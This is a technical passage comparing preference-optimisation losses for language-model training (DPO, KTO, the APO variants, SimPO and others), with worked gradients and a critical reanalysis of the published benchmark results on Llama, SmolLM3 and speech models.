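Without a reference, the loss becomes −log σ(β · m), which is DPO with a reference margin of zero on every pair. The mark is then the same whether the learner has always ranked a pair correctly or always wrongly. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with this loss, it scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.25 for DPO, even though its ranking accuracy was higher (69.7 against 60.5 percent). Its answers were also about twice as long.

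Practical methods of this kind add something to compensate. SimPO, the method introduced in *SimPO* (2024), divides each response's log-probability by its length and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed target margin γ:

loss = −log σ( β · log π(chosen) / length_chosen − β · log π(rejected) / length_rejected − γ )

*SimPO* uses no reference model and deals with the length problem that distorts many reference margins. It reports consistently better results than existing methods, including DPO, but such comparisons depend on how well DPO was tuned. Liu and colleagues note that ORPO, another method without a reference, had beaten a DPO model trained with β at 0.1. Their own DPO run with β at 0.01 beat ORPO's score of 14.7. Pan and colleagues say that SimPO is less robust, and that a model trained without a reference is more likely to forget things it knew.

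### Probabilities are not judgements of quality

None of these changes makes the loss depend on how the chosen response compares with the learner's own. In the ice example, the density answer is chosen and the cold answer is rejected. One reference model might give the density answer a probability of 0.3, the cold answer 0.1 and the better lattice answer 0.6. Another might give them 0.003, 0.001 and 0.996. The second model almost always writes the best answer, but both have a reference margin of log 3, about 1.1 nats, so the loss and gradient on this pair are identical for the same learner.

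The information about quality has to come from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the distribution that minimises the DPO loss, in which each response's probability is proportional to

π_ref(y) · ( p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y) )^(1/β)

where p_chosen and p_rejected are the probabilities that y turns up as the chosen or the rejected response. The reference supplies a starting probability, and the labels determine how far to raise or lower it. If the lattice answer never appears in the data, the ratio is undefined and no label says that it beats the density answer.

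A stronger reference can increase the weight on a pair whose responses are both worse than the learner's own, such as the earlier pair with scores of 8 and 6 for a learner whose responses score 9. If the learner is indifferent between the two, the pair gets a weight of 0.060 when a strong reference correctly prefers the 8 by 4 nats, but only 0.040 when a weak one prefers the 6 by 4 nats.

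## Objectives that fix the direction of change

DPO does not determine whether the chosen response becomes more or less probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that control this by also constraining each reward separately. The trainer first decides whether the chosen responses are better or worse than the learner's own, then picks a matching loss.

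APO-zero suits chosen responses that are better than the learner's own:

loss = −σ( r_chosen ) + σ( r_rejected )

APO-down suits chosen responses that are worse than the learner's own:

loss = σ( r_chosen ) − σ( r_chosen − r_rejected )

The rewards are DPO's log-ratios, so each loss starts at zero and can fall towards −1. APO-zero's loss approaches −1 as the chosen response becomes much more probable and the rejected one much less probable. APO-down's loss approaches −1 as both responses become less probable, with the rejected one falling by far more.

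In the ice example, suppose the density answer is chosen and the cold answer is rejected. A learner that usually gives the cold answer should train on this pair with APO-zero. A learner that usually gives the lattice answer should use APO-down, which moves it away from both answers but still teaches it that the density answer is better.

### How hard each loss pushes

The strength of each push depends on the slope of the sigmoid function:

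d(x) = σ(x) · ( 1 − σ(x) )

The slope is 0.25 at zero, 0.197 at 1 or −1, 0.105 at 2 or −2, and about 0.007 at 5 or −5. Differentiating the two losses gives

APO-zero gradient = −β · d(r_chosen) · ∇log π(chosen) + β · d(r_rejected) · ∇log π(rejected)

APO-down gradient = β · [ d(r_chosen) − d(r_chosen − r_rejected) ] · ∇log π(chosen) + β · d(r_chosen − r_rejected) · ∇log π(rejected)

Training moves against the gradient, so a positive coefficient lowers a response's probability. The table shows the push on the chosen response, then the push on the rejected one, without the factor β. A plus sign means a push toward higher probability.

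| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +0.500, −0.500 | +0.250, −0.250 | 0, −0.250 |
| 0, −1 | +0.269, −0.269 | +0.250, −0.197 | −0.053, −0.197 |
| −1, −3 | +0.119, −0.119 | +0.197, −0.045 | −0.092, −0.105 |

At the first step, APO-zero's gradient is exactly half of DPO's and points the same way. So if the two responses are similar enough that pushing the rejected one down also lowers the chosen one, this happens under APO-zero too. The losses differ once the rewards have moved. In the last row, both responses have lost probability, as in likelihood displacement. DPO still gives them equal weight, but APO-zero pushes the chosen response up more than four times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The anchor therefore mainly corrects a fall in the chosen response's probability after it has begun.

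At the first step, APO-down pushes only the rejected response down, because its two terms for the chosen response cancel (0.25 − 0.25 = 0). If the rejected response's reward reaches −1 while the chosen one's is still zero, the downward push on the chosen response is 0.25 − 0.197 = 0.053. With β at 0.1, a reward of −1 means the rejected response has become about 22,000 times less likely, so this push can take a while to build up. The chosen response may fall sooner, but only because it shares parameters with the rejected one.

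APO-down can even push the chosen response's probability up. For example, the push is +0.038 when the chosen response has a reward of −1 and the rejected response has a reward of −1.5. Once the chosen response has lost probability, APO-down pushes it down only while the rejected response's reward is more than twice as far below zero. Training from the reference model would always meet this condition in an idealised model where each response could be adjusted independently. In a real model, training on one response also affects others, which could break the condition.

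The pushes also weaken as a response's reward moves away from zero in either direction, which is called saturation. APO-zero barely pushes on a chosen response whose reward has dropped to −5, because the slope there is 0.007. DPO would give the same pair a weight of 0.993 if the rejected response's reward were still zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues, whose KTO loss saturates in the same way, see this as an advantage because a supposedly good response with a very negative reward may be mislabeled, and a saturating loss avoids fitting it. But the response might also be correct and hard to learn, in which case the learner fails to learn something it needs. They suggest using a smaller β and more passes over the data if that happens.

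The two APO losses cover two of the three ways to lower the DPO loss. Neither raises the probability of both responses, which could be best for a learner that is worse than both. If a learner usually writes 4/10 responses and trains on a pair scored 8 and 6, APO-zero lowers the probability of the 6/10 response even though it is better than the learner's usual output. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues allow for other APO losses. A mirror image of APO-down, −σ(r_rejected) − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), would favour raising both, with the chosen response rising further.

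### KTO and its reference point

KTO also fixes a direction for each response, but takes it from a binary label. It draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

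Ethayarajh and colleagues keep this structure but replace the original curve with the sigmoid, because the original is numerically unstable in training. The value of a response with log-ratio reward r is

v = λ_D · σ( r − z ) if the response is desirable

v = λ_U · σ( z − r ) if it is undesirable

where z = β · KL( learner ‖ reference )

Training maximises the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, control how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and a trainer with unequal numbers of the two should adjust them. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, λ_U would stay at 1 and λ_D would be between 10 and 15. A Llama-7B model trained with KTO still beat one trained with DPO after they discarded up to 90 percent of the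 desirable examples and reweighted the rest. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more weight instead. None of these settings depends on the strength of the model being trained.

The reference point z uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here, each response the learner would now write contributes the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began, and the divergence is the average of these logs. It starts at zero and can't be negative.

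Subtracting z is meant to stop crude changes from counting as progress. A learner could raise the reward of a desirable response by shifting its whole style, but that would also raise z, so r − z might not grow at all. Suppose a desirable response's reward has risen to 1. If z is still 0, the push on the response has weakened from 0.25 to 0.197, but if z has also risen to 1, the push is still 0.25, as if the learner had made no progress on that response.

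But z measures only how far the learner's probabilities have moved, not whether a response is better than the learner's own. Before training, z is zero both for a learner that usually gives the cold answer and for one that usually gives the lattice answer. If somebody has labelled the density answer desirable, KTO raises its probability with a weight of 0.25 for both learners. Later, z can grow by the same amount whether the learner has drifted towards better responses or worse ones.

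The term z also cannot reverse the direction of a push. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat it as a constant when they compute the gradient, so it affects only the push's strength. Training always pushes up the probability of a response labeled desirable and pushes down the probability of one labeled undesirable.

In practice, z is also a rough estimate. Generating fresh responses from the learner at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues take a small batch of training examples and match each prompt with the response to a different prompt. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative result with zero. The correct pairs would work poorly because people often picked those responses as clear examples of good or bad answers, which gives them unusually large rewards. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but it still seems to help. When they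 removed z while training a model based on Mistral-7B, its score dropped from 53.5 to 49.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6 to 49.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

### KTO on pairs, and on strong learners

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues derive a version of KTO for preference pairs, which they call KTO-pair:

loss = −σ( r_chosen − z ) − σ( z − r_rejected )

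When z is zero, this loss equals the APO-zero loss minus 1, so the two have identical gradients. If the learner has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses, the estimate of z soon approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that trainers can then skip estimating it. When z is positive, the chosen response's reward has to rise above z to count as a gain, while the rejected response's reward can stay positive as long as it is below z.

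KTO-pair, like APO-zero, always pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore warn that a KTO-style loss may make a strong learner worse if the data consists mostly of responses weaker than its own. Saturation gives little protection, because the push starts at full strength on every chosen response, including those the learner should avoid.

This warning may seem to conflict with one of the main findings about KTO, that a sufficiently good pretrained model can skip supervised fine-tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters using KTO alone, and the results were competitive with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO. No other method they tested could do this. Models trained with DPO alone wrote much longer answers, rambled and made up entire conversations.

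D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain the difference by how each objective changes the probability of the chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning raises it, and KTO does so on its own, whereas DPO may not. This explanation works only if the chosen responses are better than the model's own, which was very likely true here. The Llama models had been pretrained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and people had written many of the responses they learned from. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the same two Llama models matched the dataset's preferred responses only after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. "Sufficiently good" here means good enough to learn from the data without supervised fine-tuning first, which is a much weaker requirement than producing better responses than those in the data.

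Ethayarajh and colleagues make one allowance for strong learners by recommending a β between 0.1 and 0.5 when the reference model already performs very well. They used 0.25 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A larger β makes the push towards a desirable response fade sooner as that response becomes more likely. If the response has become 55 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and z is zero, the push still has 96 percent of its starting strength at a β of 0.1 but only 42 percent at 0.5. A larger β therefore limits how far a strong learner moves towards the response without changing the direction.

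### Can other anchors lower the chosen response?

Several other methods constrain how the chosen response's probability changes. A strong learner already writes something better than the chosen response, so it matters most whether the loss can lower that probability by design.

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) add an anchor to DPO for models that answer questions about images. The extra term is

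−log σ( r_chosen − δ )

where δ is a fixed threshold, set to zero by default. The term pushes the chosen response up with weight σ(δ − r_chosen), which is 0.5 at the start. If the chosen response loses probability, the weight increases towards 1, unlike APO-zero's, which fades. A trainer can lower δ, and at −2 the starting weight would be only 0.119, but no value of δ makes the push downward. The anchor rests on the assumption that chosen responses are often of high quality. That may well be true for the learners in the experiments, which had 3 and 7 billion parameters.

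The anchor helped more in full mDPO, which also includes a loss that teaches the model to use the image, than when added to DPO alone. On MMHalBench, a test of made-up content in answers about images, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.96 out of 6 with full mDPO and 2.50 when the anchor was removed. Adding only the anchor to DPO raised the score from 2.28 to 2.36. A second anchor that pushed the rejected response's reward below zero made little difference.

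Other methods, such as the recent SLIME (Afanasyev and Iov), add a term that directly rewards making the chosen response probable. SLIME's term has a constant slope, so its upward push stays the same however probable the response becomes. SLIME also discourages very low probabilities for individual tokens in the rejected response. Once the chosen response leads by a set margin, the term that separates the two responses drops to zero, and the remaining terms only push probabilities up.

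The constant push helped in their tests. Removing it from the training of Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked out of ten, from 6.15 to 5.21. That was the largest drop on this benchmark from removing any one term. The Qwen3-4B result is more informative about strong learners because that model could already follow instructions. It scored 5.95 before any of this training, 5.40 after supervised fine-tuning on part of UltraFeedback, and 5.93 after SLIME. Training on the chosen responses brought it roughly back to where it began. That would make sense if the responses were no better than its own, though fine-tuning can lower a score for other reasons.

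D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count earlier losses with added likelihood terms as variants of APO, but object that none of them adapts to the relationship between the model and the data or can lower the chosen response's likelihood when necessary. The same objection applies to SLIME.

Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) is a less clear case. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes it as acting on the chosen and rejected rewards separately and counterbalancing growth in the chosen reward. This can restrain the chosen response, but the restraint depends on how far its reward has already risen. A learner whose initial responses were better than the chosen ones would still receive no signal to move away from the chosen ones.

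Vu and colleagues also checked which way the probabilities moved when they trained CosyVoice, a text-to-speech model, to prefer real recordings to its own output. With β at 0.1, the recordings' average log-probability per token fell by 0.348 under DPO but rose, as intended, by 0.083 under APO-zero and by 0.033 under NCA.

A rise in probability did not always improve the speech, however. With a second speech model, APO-zero raised the recordings' log-probability by 0.138 per token, but the word error rate, the share of words a listener or transcriber would get wrong, rose from 9.50 to 11.78 percent. When CosyVoice was trained on synthetic speech from a stronger system, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen speech yet cut the error rate from 3.87 to 3.27 percent. Fixing the direction of change gives the trainer more control, but the trainer still has to choose the right direction, and the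 chosen examples have to teach something useful.

The uncertainty-aware anchor is a different kind of object. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) propose a method called UAPO, with the loss

loss = −log σ( r_chosen − r_anchor ) − log σ( r_anchor − r_rejected )

The anchor's reward, r_anchor, is a score for the prompt that the model learns during training. Each response is compared with the anchor, so the data need not come in pairs. If a prompt has one good response and three bad ones, all four can be used. Wang, Jia and colleagues designed the method to handle inconsistent labels, and they argue that a learned anchor is more efficient than KTO's estimate of z.

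UAPO raises the chosen response's reward relative to the anchor, so it can't be used to lower that reward deliberately. It doesn't guarantee that the reward rises either, because adding the same amount to all three rewards leaves the loss unchanged, as adding the same amount to both does in DPO. The anchor marks a boundary between the good and bad responses in the dataset, and a strong learner's own responses may all lie above it.

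Papers use "anchored" and "APO" to mean different things. The mDPO paper calls its threshold term "anchored preference optimization", but the formula differs from both of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' losses. *APO* (Wang, 2025) uses "APO" for alpha-divergence preference optimization, a reinforcement learning method for groups of responses sampled from the learner. Wang calls the method "anchored" because it measures log-probabilities relative to an earlier version of the learner. By that definition DPO would be anchored too, since its rewards are relative to a reference model.

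### Deciding whether a response beats the learner

Of the losses above, only APO-down is designed for chosen responses that are worse than the learner's own. The preference label doesn't show whether they are worse, so using APO-down correctly requires a separate estimate. The source of the responses gives a reasonable first guess, since a stronger model's revisions are probably better than the learner's originals and a weaker model's responses are probably worse. In their experiments, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues apply one loss to a whole dataset at a time, and their benchmark results mostly favour the variant they expected.

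A dataset is rarely uniform, though. If 80 percent of the chosen responses were worse than the learner's own and 20 percent were better, APO-down would suit most of the data but would also lower the probability of the better responses, which are the most worth learning from. APO-zero would wrongly raise the probability of the 80 percent that were worse.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the loss separately for each pair, using an off-the-shelf reward model to score the pairs before training. They leave testing this to future work.

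The scores of the two responses in a pair would not be enough to choose the objective, because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. The trainer would also need to sample responses from the learner to the same prompt and score those. Suppose four of them score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, which average 1.0. If the chosen response scores 0.6 and the rejected one −0.3, the chosen response has a positive score and beats the rejected one, but it is below the learner's average, so APO-down suits this pair.

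This adds a good deal of work, since four samples for each of 32,000 prompts would mean generating and scoring 128,000 responses. A trainer who had done that could build preference pairs from the learner's own responses instead. The per-pair method is therefore most attractive when the existing dataset contains something the learner's samples lack, such as correct solutions to problems the learner usually gets wrong.

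Errors in the reward model could also push a response's probability in the wrong direction. A bias towards long answers could make a long but mediocre chosen response appear better than the learner's concise ones, and APO-zero would then raise its probability. If the learner had previously trained against the same reward model, the scores could instead favour the learner's responses, because it may have learned to score well without writing better answers. Small errors should do less harm when the chosen response is close to the learner's average. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the choice of loss made less difference on pairs of Llama's own responses, where the chosen ones were only slightly better than its average.

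The right choice can also change during training. A chosen response that scores 8 is worth making more likely while the learner averages 7, but not after the learner's average reaches 8.5. APO-zero's push on the chosen response weakens as that response becomes more likely, but too slowly to solve this problem. With β at 0.1, the push still has 42 percent of its starting strength when the response is about 485 million times as likely as it was under the reference model. A trainer would have to sample from the learner again periodically and repeat the comparison, much as reinforcement learning re-estimates its baseline while the learner improves.

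## Tests of anchored objectives on real models

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues kept one learner, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and varied the responses it was trained on. If relative quality decides which loss works, APO-down should work best when the chosen responses are worse than Llama's own, and APO-zero should work best when they are better. A direct test of whether desirability depends on the model would train a weak learner and a strong one on the same pairs, then check whether they need different losses.

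### Four datasets from the same prompts

All four datasets use the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table's last column gives the average overlap between the two responses in a pair, measured as the tokens they share as a percentage of all distinct tokens in either.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Better of two responses by other models | The worse one | 18% |
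| On-policy | Better of two Llama responses | The worse one | 39% |
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of a Llama response | The Llama response | 43% |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own response | A Llama response | 24% |

The off-policy judgements came with UltraFeedback, and GPT-4-turbo judged the on-policy pairs. The researchers discarded badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much, which left 32,000 pairs in the on-policy dataset and about 29,000 in each of the others.

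CLAIR stands for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. The prompt tells GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher and make a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying everything that needs no correction. In one example, a user asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. The revision corrects the first count and keeps the outline, but also adds an unnecessary remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Revisions differed from the originals by an average of 1,108 single-character edits, so "minimal" is a loose description. The average for Stronger Preferred was 1,607.

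D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset with DPO, KTO-pair, APO-zero, APO-down and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. They trained for 18 epochs in each run, saved a checkpoint after every epoch, and set β to 0.1 for every loss that uses it.

They scored the checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, drawn from existing benchmarks. GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether a model's response agrees with the known answer. Model rankings on this test have a rank correlation of 0.96 with rankings from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Before training, Llama scored 41.45 percent on the June 2024 questions, 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo.

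### Results on the June questions

Each cell gives the percentage-point change in Llama's score at the best of the 18 checkpoints, followed by the average change across all 18.

| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | Fine-tuning | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | +1.10 / −0.74 | −1.00 / −2.89 | −1.95 / −1.63 | +0.80 / −1.99 | +2.70 / +0.64 |
| On-policy | +4.00 / +0.56 | +2.45 / −0.51 | +0.65 / −0.91 | +4.65 / +0.02 | +3.65 / +1.60 |
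| CLAIR | +0.55 / −1.68 | +2.15 / +0.79 | +0.95 / −1.63 | +7.65 / +2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.20 / −5.21 | +2.45 / +0.49 | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

(One cell must contain an error. A best score can't be lower than the average, as it is for fine-tuning on off-policy data.)

The off-policy and CLAIR results support the claim. On the off-policy data, where weaker models wrote most of the chosen responses, APO-down beat APO-zero by 1.90 points at the best checkpoint and 2.63 on average. On CLAIR, APO-zero beat APO-down by 8.70 points at the best checkpoint and 8.15 on average. KTO-pair, which always pushes up the likelihood of chosen responses, made Llama worse at every off-policy checkpoint.

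The losses also moved probabilities in the intended directions. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, APO-zero consistently produced the highest rewards for both responses and APO-down the lowest. The differences in scores are therefore unlikely to come from a loss failing to move probabilities as intended.

The CLAIR result is much more reliable than the off-policy one. The June test has 988 questions, so a score near 45 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points if each answer is scored as right or wrong. CLAIR's gap of 8.70 points is well beyond that, but the off-policy gap of 1.90 could easily be due to chance.

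AlpacaEval 2 gives some independent support. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran it only on each run's two best checkpoints by MixEval-Hard score and averaged the results. On the off-policy data, Llama's length-corrected score rose by 2.40 points with APO-down and fell by 2.42 with APO-zero. On CLAIR, it rose by 5.08 with APO-zero and fell by 6.30 with APO-down. DPO gained 2.94 on the off-policy data, slightly more than APO-down.

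The off-policy result was weaker on a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, from August 2024. APO-down still came first, but its best checkpoint gained 4.80 points, only slightly more than APO-zero's 4.65 or KTO-pair's 4.05. The average gains differed more, at 3.52 points for APO-down, 1.26 for APO-zero and 1.18 for KTO-pair. Even fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the average score by 0.42 points.

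These were the same training runs scored on different questions. The prediction that APO-down would do best held both times, but the prediction that making weaker responses more likely would harm Llama held only in June. Training on a response that is worse than Llama's overall can still improve Llama on a particular set of questions.

### Pairs of Llama's own responses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say APO-zero does better on the on-policy data because the chosen responses are slightly better than Llama's average response. On the June questions, APO-zero did gain more at its best checkpoint (4.65 points against 3.65 for APO-down), but averaged across checkpoints, APO-down gained 1.60 points and APO-zero almost nothing. On the August questions, APO-zero again gained more at its best checkpoint (5.35 against 4.25) and less on average (2.19 against 3.06). APO-down gained 7.63 points on AlpacaEval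 2, the largest gain in the whole experiment.

A mixed result makes sense for this kind of data. Suppose Llama's two responses to a prompt are independent samples and the judge always picks the better one. A quarter of the time, both will fall below the median quality of Llama's responses to that prompt. The chosen response is then worse than Llama's typical response, but APO-zero still makes it more likely. On most of the other pairs, APO-down wrongly makes a better-than-typical response less likely, but these responses are often only a little better, so the error may do little harm.

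DPO also averaged higher than APO-zero on these pairs in both June and August. A trainer who followed the rule and picked APO-zero in advance would have gained little or nothing over DPO.

### Better responses that made Llama worse

The results on Stronger Preferred fit the claim least well. The chosen responses came from a much stronger model than Llama, so APO-zero should have improved Llama, but the best checkpoint scored 1.70 points below the original model. The best checkpoint trained on CLAIR scored 7.65 points above the original, using the same loss and improvements written by the same stronger model.

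D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two responses in a pair contrast. Training can lower a preference loss by exploiting anything that separates the chosen response from the rejected one. When GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's answer, as in CLAIR, the two versions differ mostly in changes meant to improve the answer. An answer GPT-4-turbo writes from scratch may also differ in layout, tone, order and choice of examples, and the loss does not distinguish these differences from improvements.

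The loss makes this plausible. APO-zero's upward and downward pushes are equally strong at the first step, so they cancel where both responses begin with the same words. They cancel only partly in later shared passages, which follow different text, but a CLAIR pair should still concentrate the change on the edits. In a Stronger Preferred pair, much more of the downward push applies to ordinary wording that there is no reason to train Llama to avoid.

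Fine-tuning, which ignores the rejected response, was the only method that improved Llama on Stronger Preferred in June, by at most 2.45 points. It also did better on Stronger Preferred than on CLAIR. GPT-4-turbo's own answers were therefore at least as useful to imitate as its revisions, and the harm probably came from pushing Llama away from its own answers.

The rewards and log-probabilities on held-out pairs followed very similar paths for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, although one dataset improved the model and the other damaged it. A trainer would not have seen the damage in those curves.

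The August figures for Stronger Preferred give APO-zero a best result of −4.85 and an average of −12.02, and APO-down +1.65 and +0.16. These entries may be swapped, since exchanging them would bring both objectives close to their June results. Fine-tuning scored highest whether or not they are swapped, with a best result of +5.05 and an average of +2.73.

The trainer therefore can't choose a loss just by comparing the two responses' scores with the learner's. The trainer also needs to know whether the differences between the responses are what make the chosen one better.

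### Labels without pairs

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with unpaired labels, the kind they discussed in their remark about desirability. They split the pairs into individually labelled responses and trained Llama with the original KTO loss and with an unpaired version of APO-zero, which fixes KTO's reference point at zero.

On the off-policy data, the average June score fell by 2.70 points with KTO and 3.67 with unpaired APO-zero. On CLAIR, it rose by 1.47 with KTO but fell by 1.49 with unpaired APO-zero. The off-policy result fits the warning against taking a desirable label at face value, although both losses again raised the average August score. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test an unpaired loss that lowers the probability of weak responses labelled desirable, so we can't tell from this experiment whether such a loss would have helped.

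### The best of 18 checkpoints

According to the abstract, CLAIR and APO-zero closed 45 percent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. That figure is the 7.65-point gain at the best checkpoint divided by the 17-point gap. With the average gain of 2.93 points, it would be 17 percent.

Choosing the best of 18 scores inflates the result even when the checkpoints are equally good. The scores in this run had a standard deviation of 1.98 points. If they had varied purely at random, following a normal distribution, the best would typically have been about 3.6 points above the average. It was 4.7 points above. Some of the variation surely reflects real changes during training, but a trainer who picked a checkpoint using other questions should expect a smaller gain.

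The results on the August questions partly address this concern, because APO-zero on CLAIR gained 4.39 points on average and had the best result of any combination. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report a separate maximum for each set of questions. They don't report how the best June checkpoint scored on the August questions, which would be a cleaner test.

The gain was also uneven across subjects. At the best CLAIR checkpoint, the score on 267 trivia questions rose from 34.3 to 49.2 percent, which accounts for about 4 of the 7.65 points. The score on 231 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7 to 39.0 percent. Llama probably didn't learn many new trivia facts from 29,000 general prompts, so some of the improvement may come from how it answers. Its responses to AlpacaEval prompts had become about 520 characters longer, and a longer response is more likely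 to include the expected answer.

The standard deviations are across checkpoints within one run, so they don't measure how much results would vary if the run were repeated. Llama was the only learner, so the experiment changed the relation between learner and data only by changing the data. This also changed who wrote the responses, how familiar they were to Llama, and how similar the two responses in each pair were.

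### SmolLM3

Later work has used APO more than it has tested the idea behind it. *SmolLM3* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, describes a small open model with 3 billion parameters that can either answer directly or reason at length first. The company chose APO after it outperformed DPO in internal comparisons.

Hugging Face had no suitable preference data for the reasoning mode, so it made its own. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with about ten times as many parameters as SmolLM3, wrote the chosen responses, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. SmolLM3's ability very likely lay between the two, so making the chosen responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable should help.

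Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the team compared several preference losses by training a fine-tuned checkpoint for one epoch on instruction-following prompts. APO-zero raised the checkpoint's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 15 to 20 percentage points. It also had the best overall results on tests outside the training domain, so the team kept it for the remaining experiments. The team recommends generating pairs from a strong and a weak model, then trying different losses.

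As in Stronger Preferred, a stronger model wrote the chosen responses in these pairs from scratch, yet APO-zero worked well. One possible reason is that both responses came from the same model family, so they may have differed less in style. Another is that the rejected responses came from a weaker model, so training did not push SmolLM3 directly away from its own answers. Hugging Face did not test either explanation.

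The team also varied β from 0.01 to 0.99 and got the best results at 0.1. Lower values made the model worse than it had been before preference training. A low β lets the learner move further from the reference model, although the Playbook states the opposite. Results were fairly stable with between 2,000 and 340,000 training pairs, though the reasoning mode's results declined beyond 100,000. All these experiments used the same 3-billion-parameter learner.

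### A hinge loss for a very small model

Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, changed the shape of APO-zero's push. Using the log-ratio rewards defined earlier, their loss is

loss = max(0, 1 − r_chosen) + max(0, 1 + r_rejected)

The push on each response stays constant until that response's reward has moved by 1 in the intended direction, then stops, whereas APO-zero's push fades gradually.

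One test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. GPT-4-turbo compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 prompts. The original Qwen model won 32.9 percent of the comparisons, rising to 34.0 percent after training with APO-zero, 34.4 with DPO and 36.0 with the hinge loss. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the hinge loss's two-point advantage over APO-zero could be chance. After a correction for answer length, APO-zero scored slightly below the original model.

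Yao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the cutoff, which should let training focus on difficult pairs. But they also observed in early runs that rewards rarely reached the cutoff, even late in training. If that was also true of the final run, the constant push is a more likely explanation than the cutoff.

They consider APO-zero suited to weak models because their initial probabilities are often hard to distinguish from the reference model's, but that is true of any learner that starts as a copy of its reference. A better reason is that a model this small probably writes worse responses than the chosen ones. The experiment doesn't test this reason either, because it has only one learner and does not include APO-down.

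### Two learners in text-to-speech

In their text-to-speech experiments, Vu and colleagues trained GPT-SoVITS as well as CosyVoice, though not to test the effect of strength. The table gives word error rates on one test set, in percent, for training with β at 0.1. On the same measure, the real recordings had an error rate of 3.40 and the synthetic speech 2.80.

| Learner | Chosen speech | Before | DPO | APO-zero |
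|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Real recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 3.73 |
| CosyVoice | Synthetic | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Real recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 11.78 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Synthetic | 9.50 | 7.54 | 6.73 |

By this measure, the chosen speech was better than either learner's own, and GPT-SoVITS had much more room to improve. With synthetic speech, APO-zero helped both learners, but it helped GPT-SoVITS, the weaker one, more (2.77 points against 0.55 for CosyVoice). With real recordings, it helped CosyVoice slightly and made GPT-SoVITS worse. GPT-SoVITS was not the weaker learner on a second test set, where both started at 4.27 percent. On that set, training on the real recordings with APO-zero improved both, to 3.70 and 3.83 percent.

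APO-zero was also less sensitive to β than DPO. When Vu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 for CosyVoice with real recordings, the error rate reached 29.78 percent with DPO and 3.77 percent with APO-zero. They point out that the same β doesn't make different losses equally strong, so this is not a comparison of equally intense training.

The speech experiment also shows that a clear recording can become a mediocre training target for a particular learner. Before training, each recording must be converted into the learner's own speech tokens, the units it uses in place of words. For CosyVoice, this conversion removed most of the real recordings' advantage in accuracy but raised the error rate of the synthetic speech only from 2.7 to 2.9 percent. The two models differ in their speech tokens and overall design as well as their error rates, so differences between their results can't be attributed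 to strength alone.

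## Learning from pairs weaker than the learner

A response that is a bad target to imitate can still be useful as the preferred response in a pair. A learner that usually gives the lattice answer about ice would get worse by copying the density answer. But a pair that ranks the density answer above the cold answer also contains a more general lesson, that an explanation should name a mechanism. A learner that applied this lesson to its own answers could end up giving better answers than either response in the pair.

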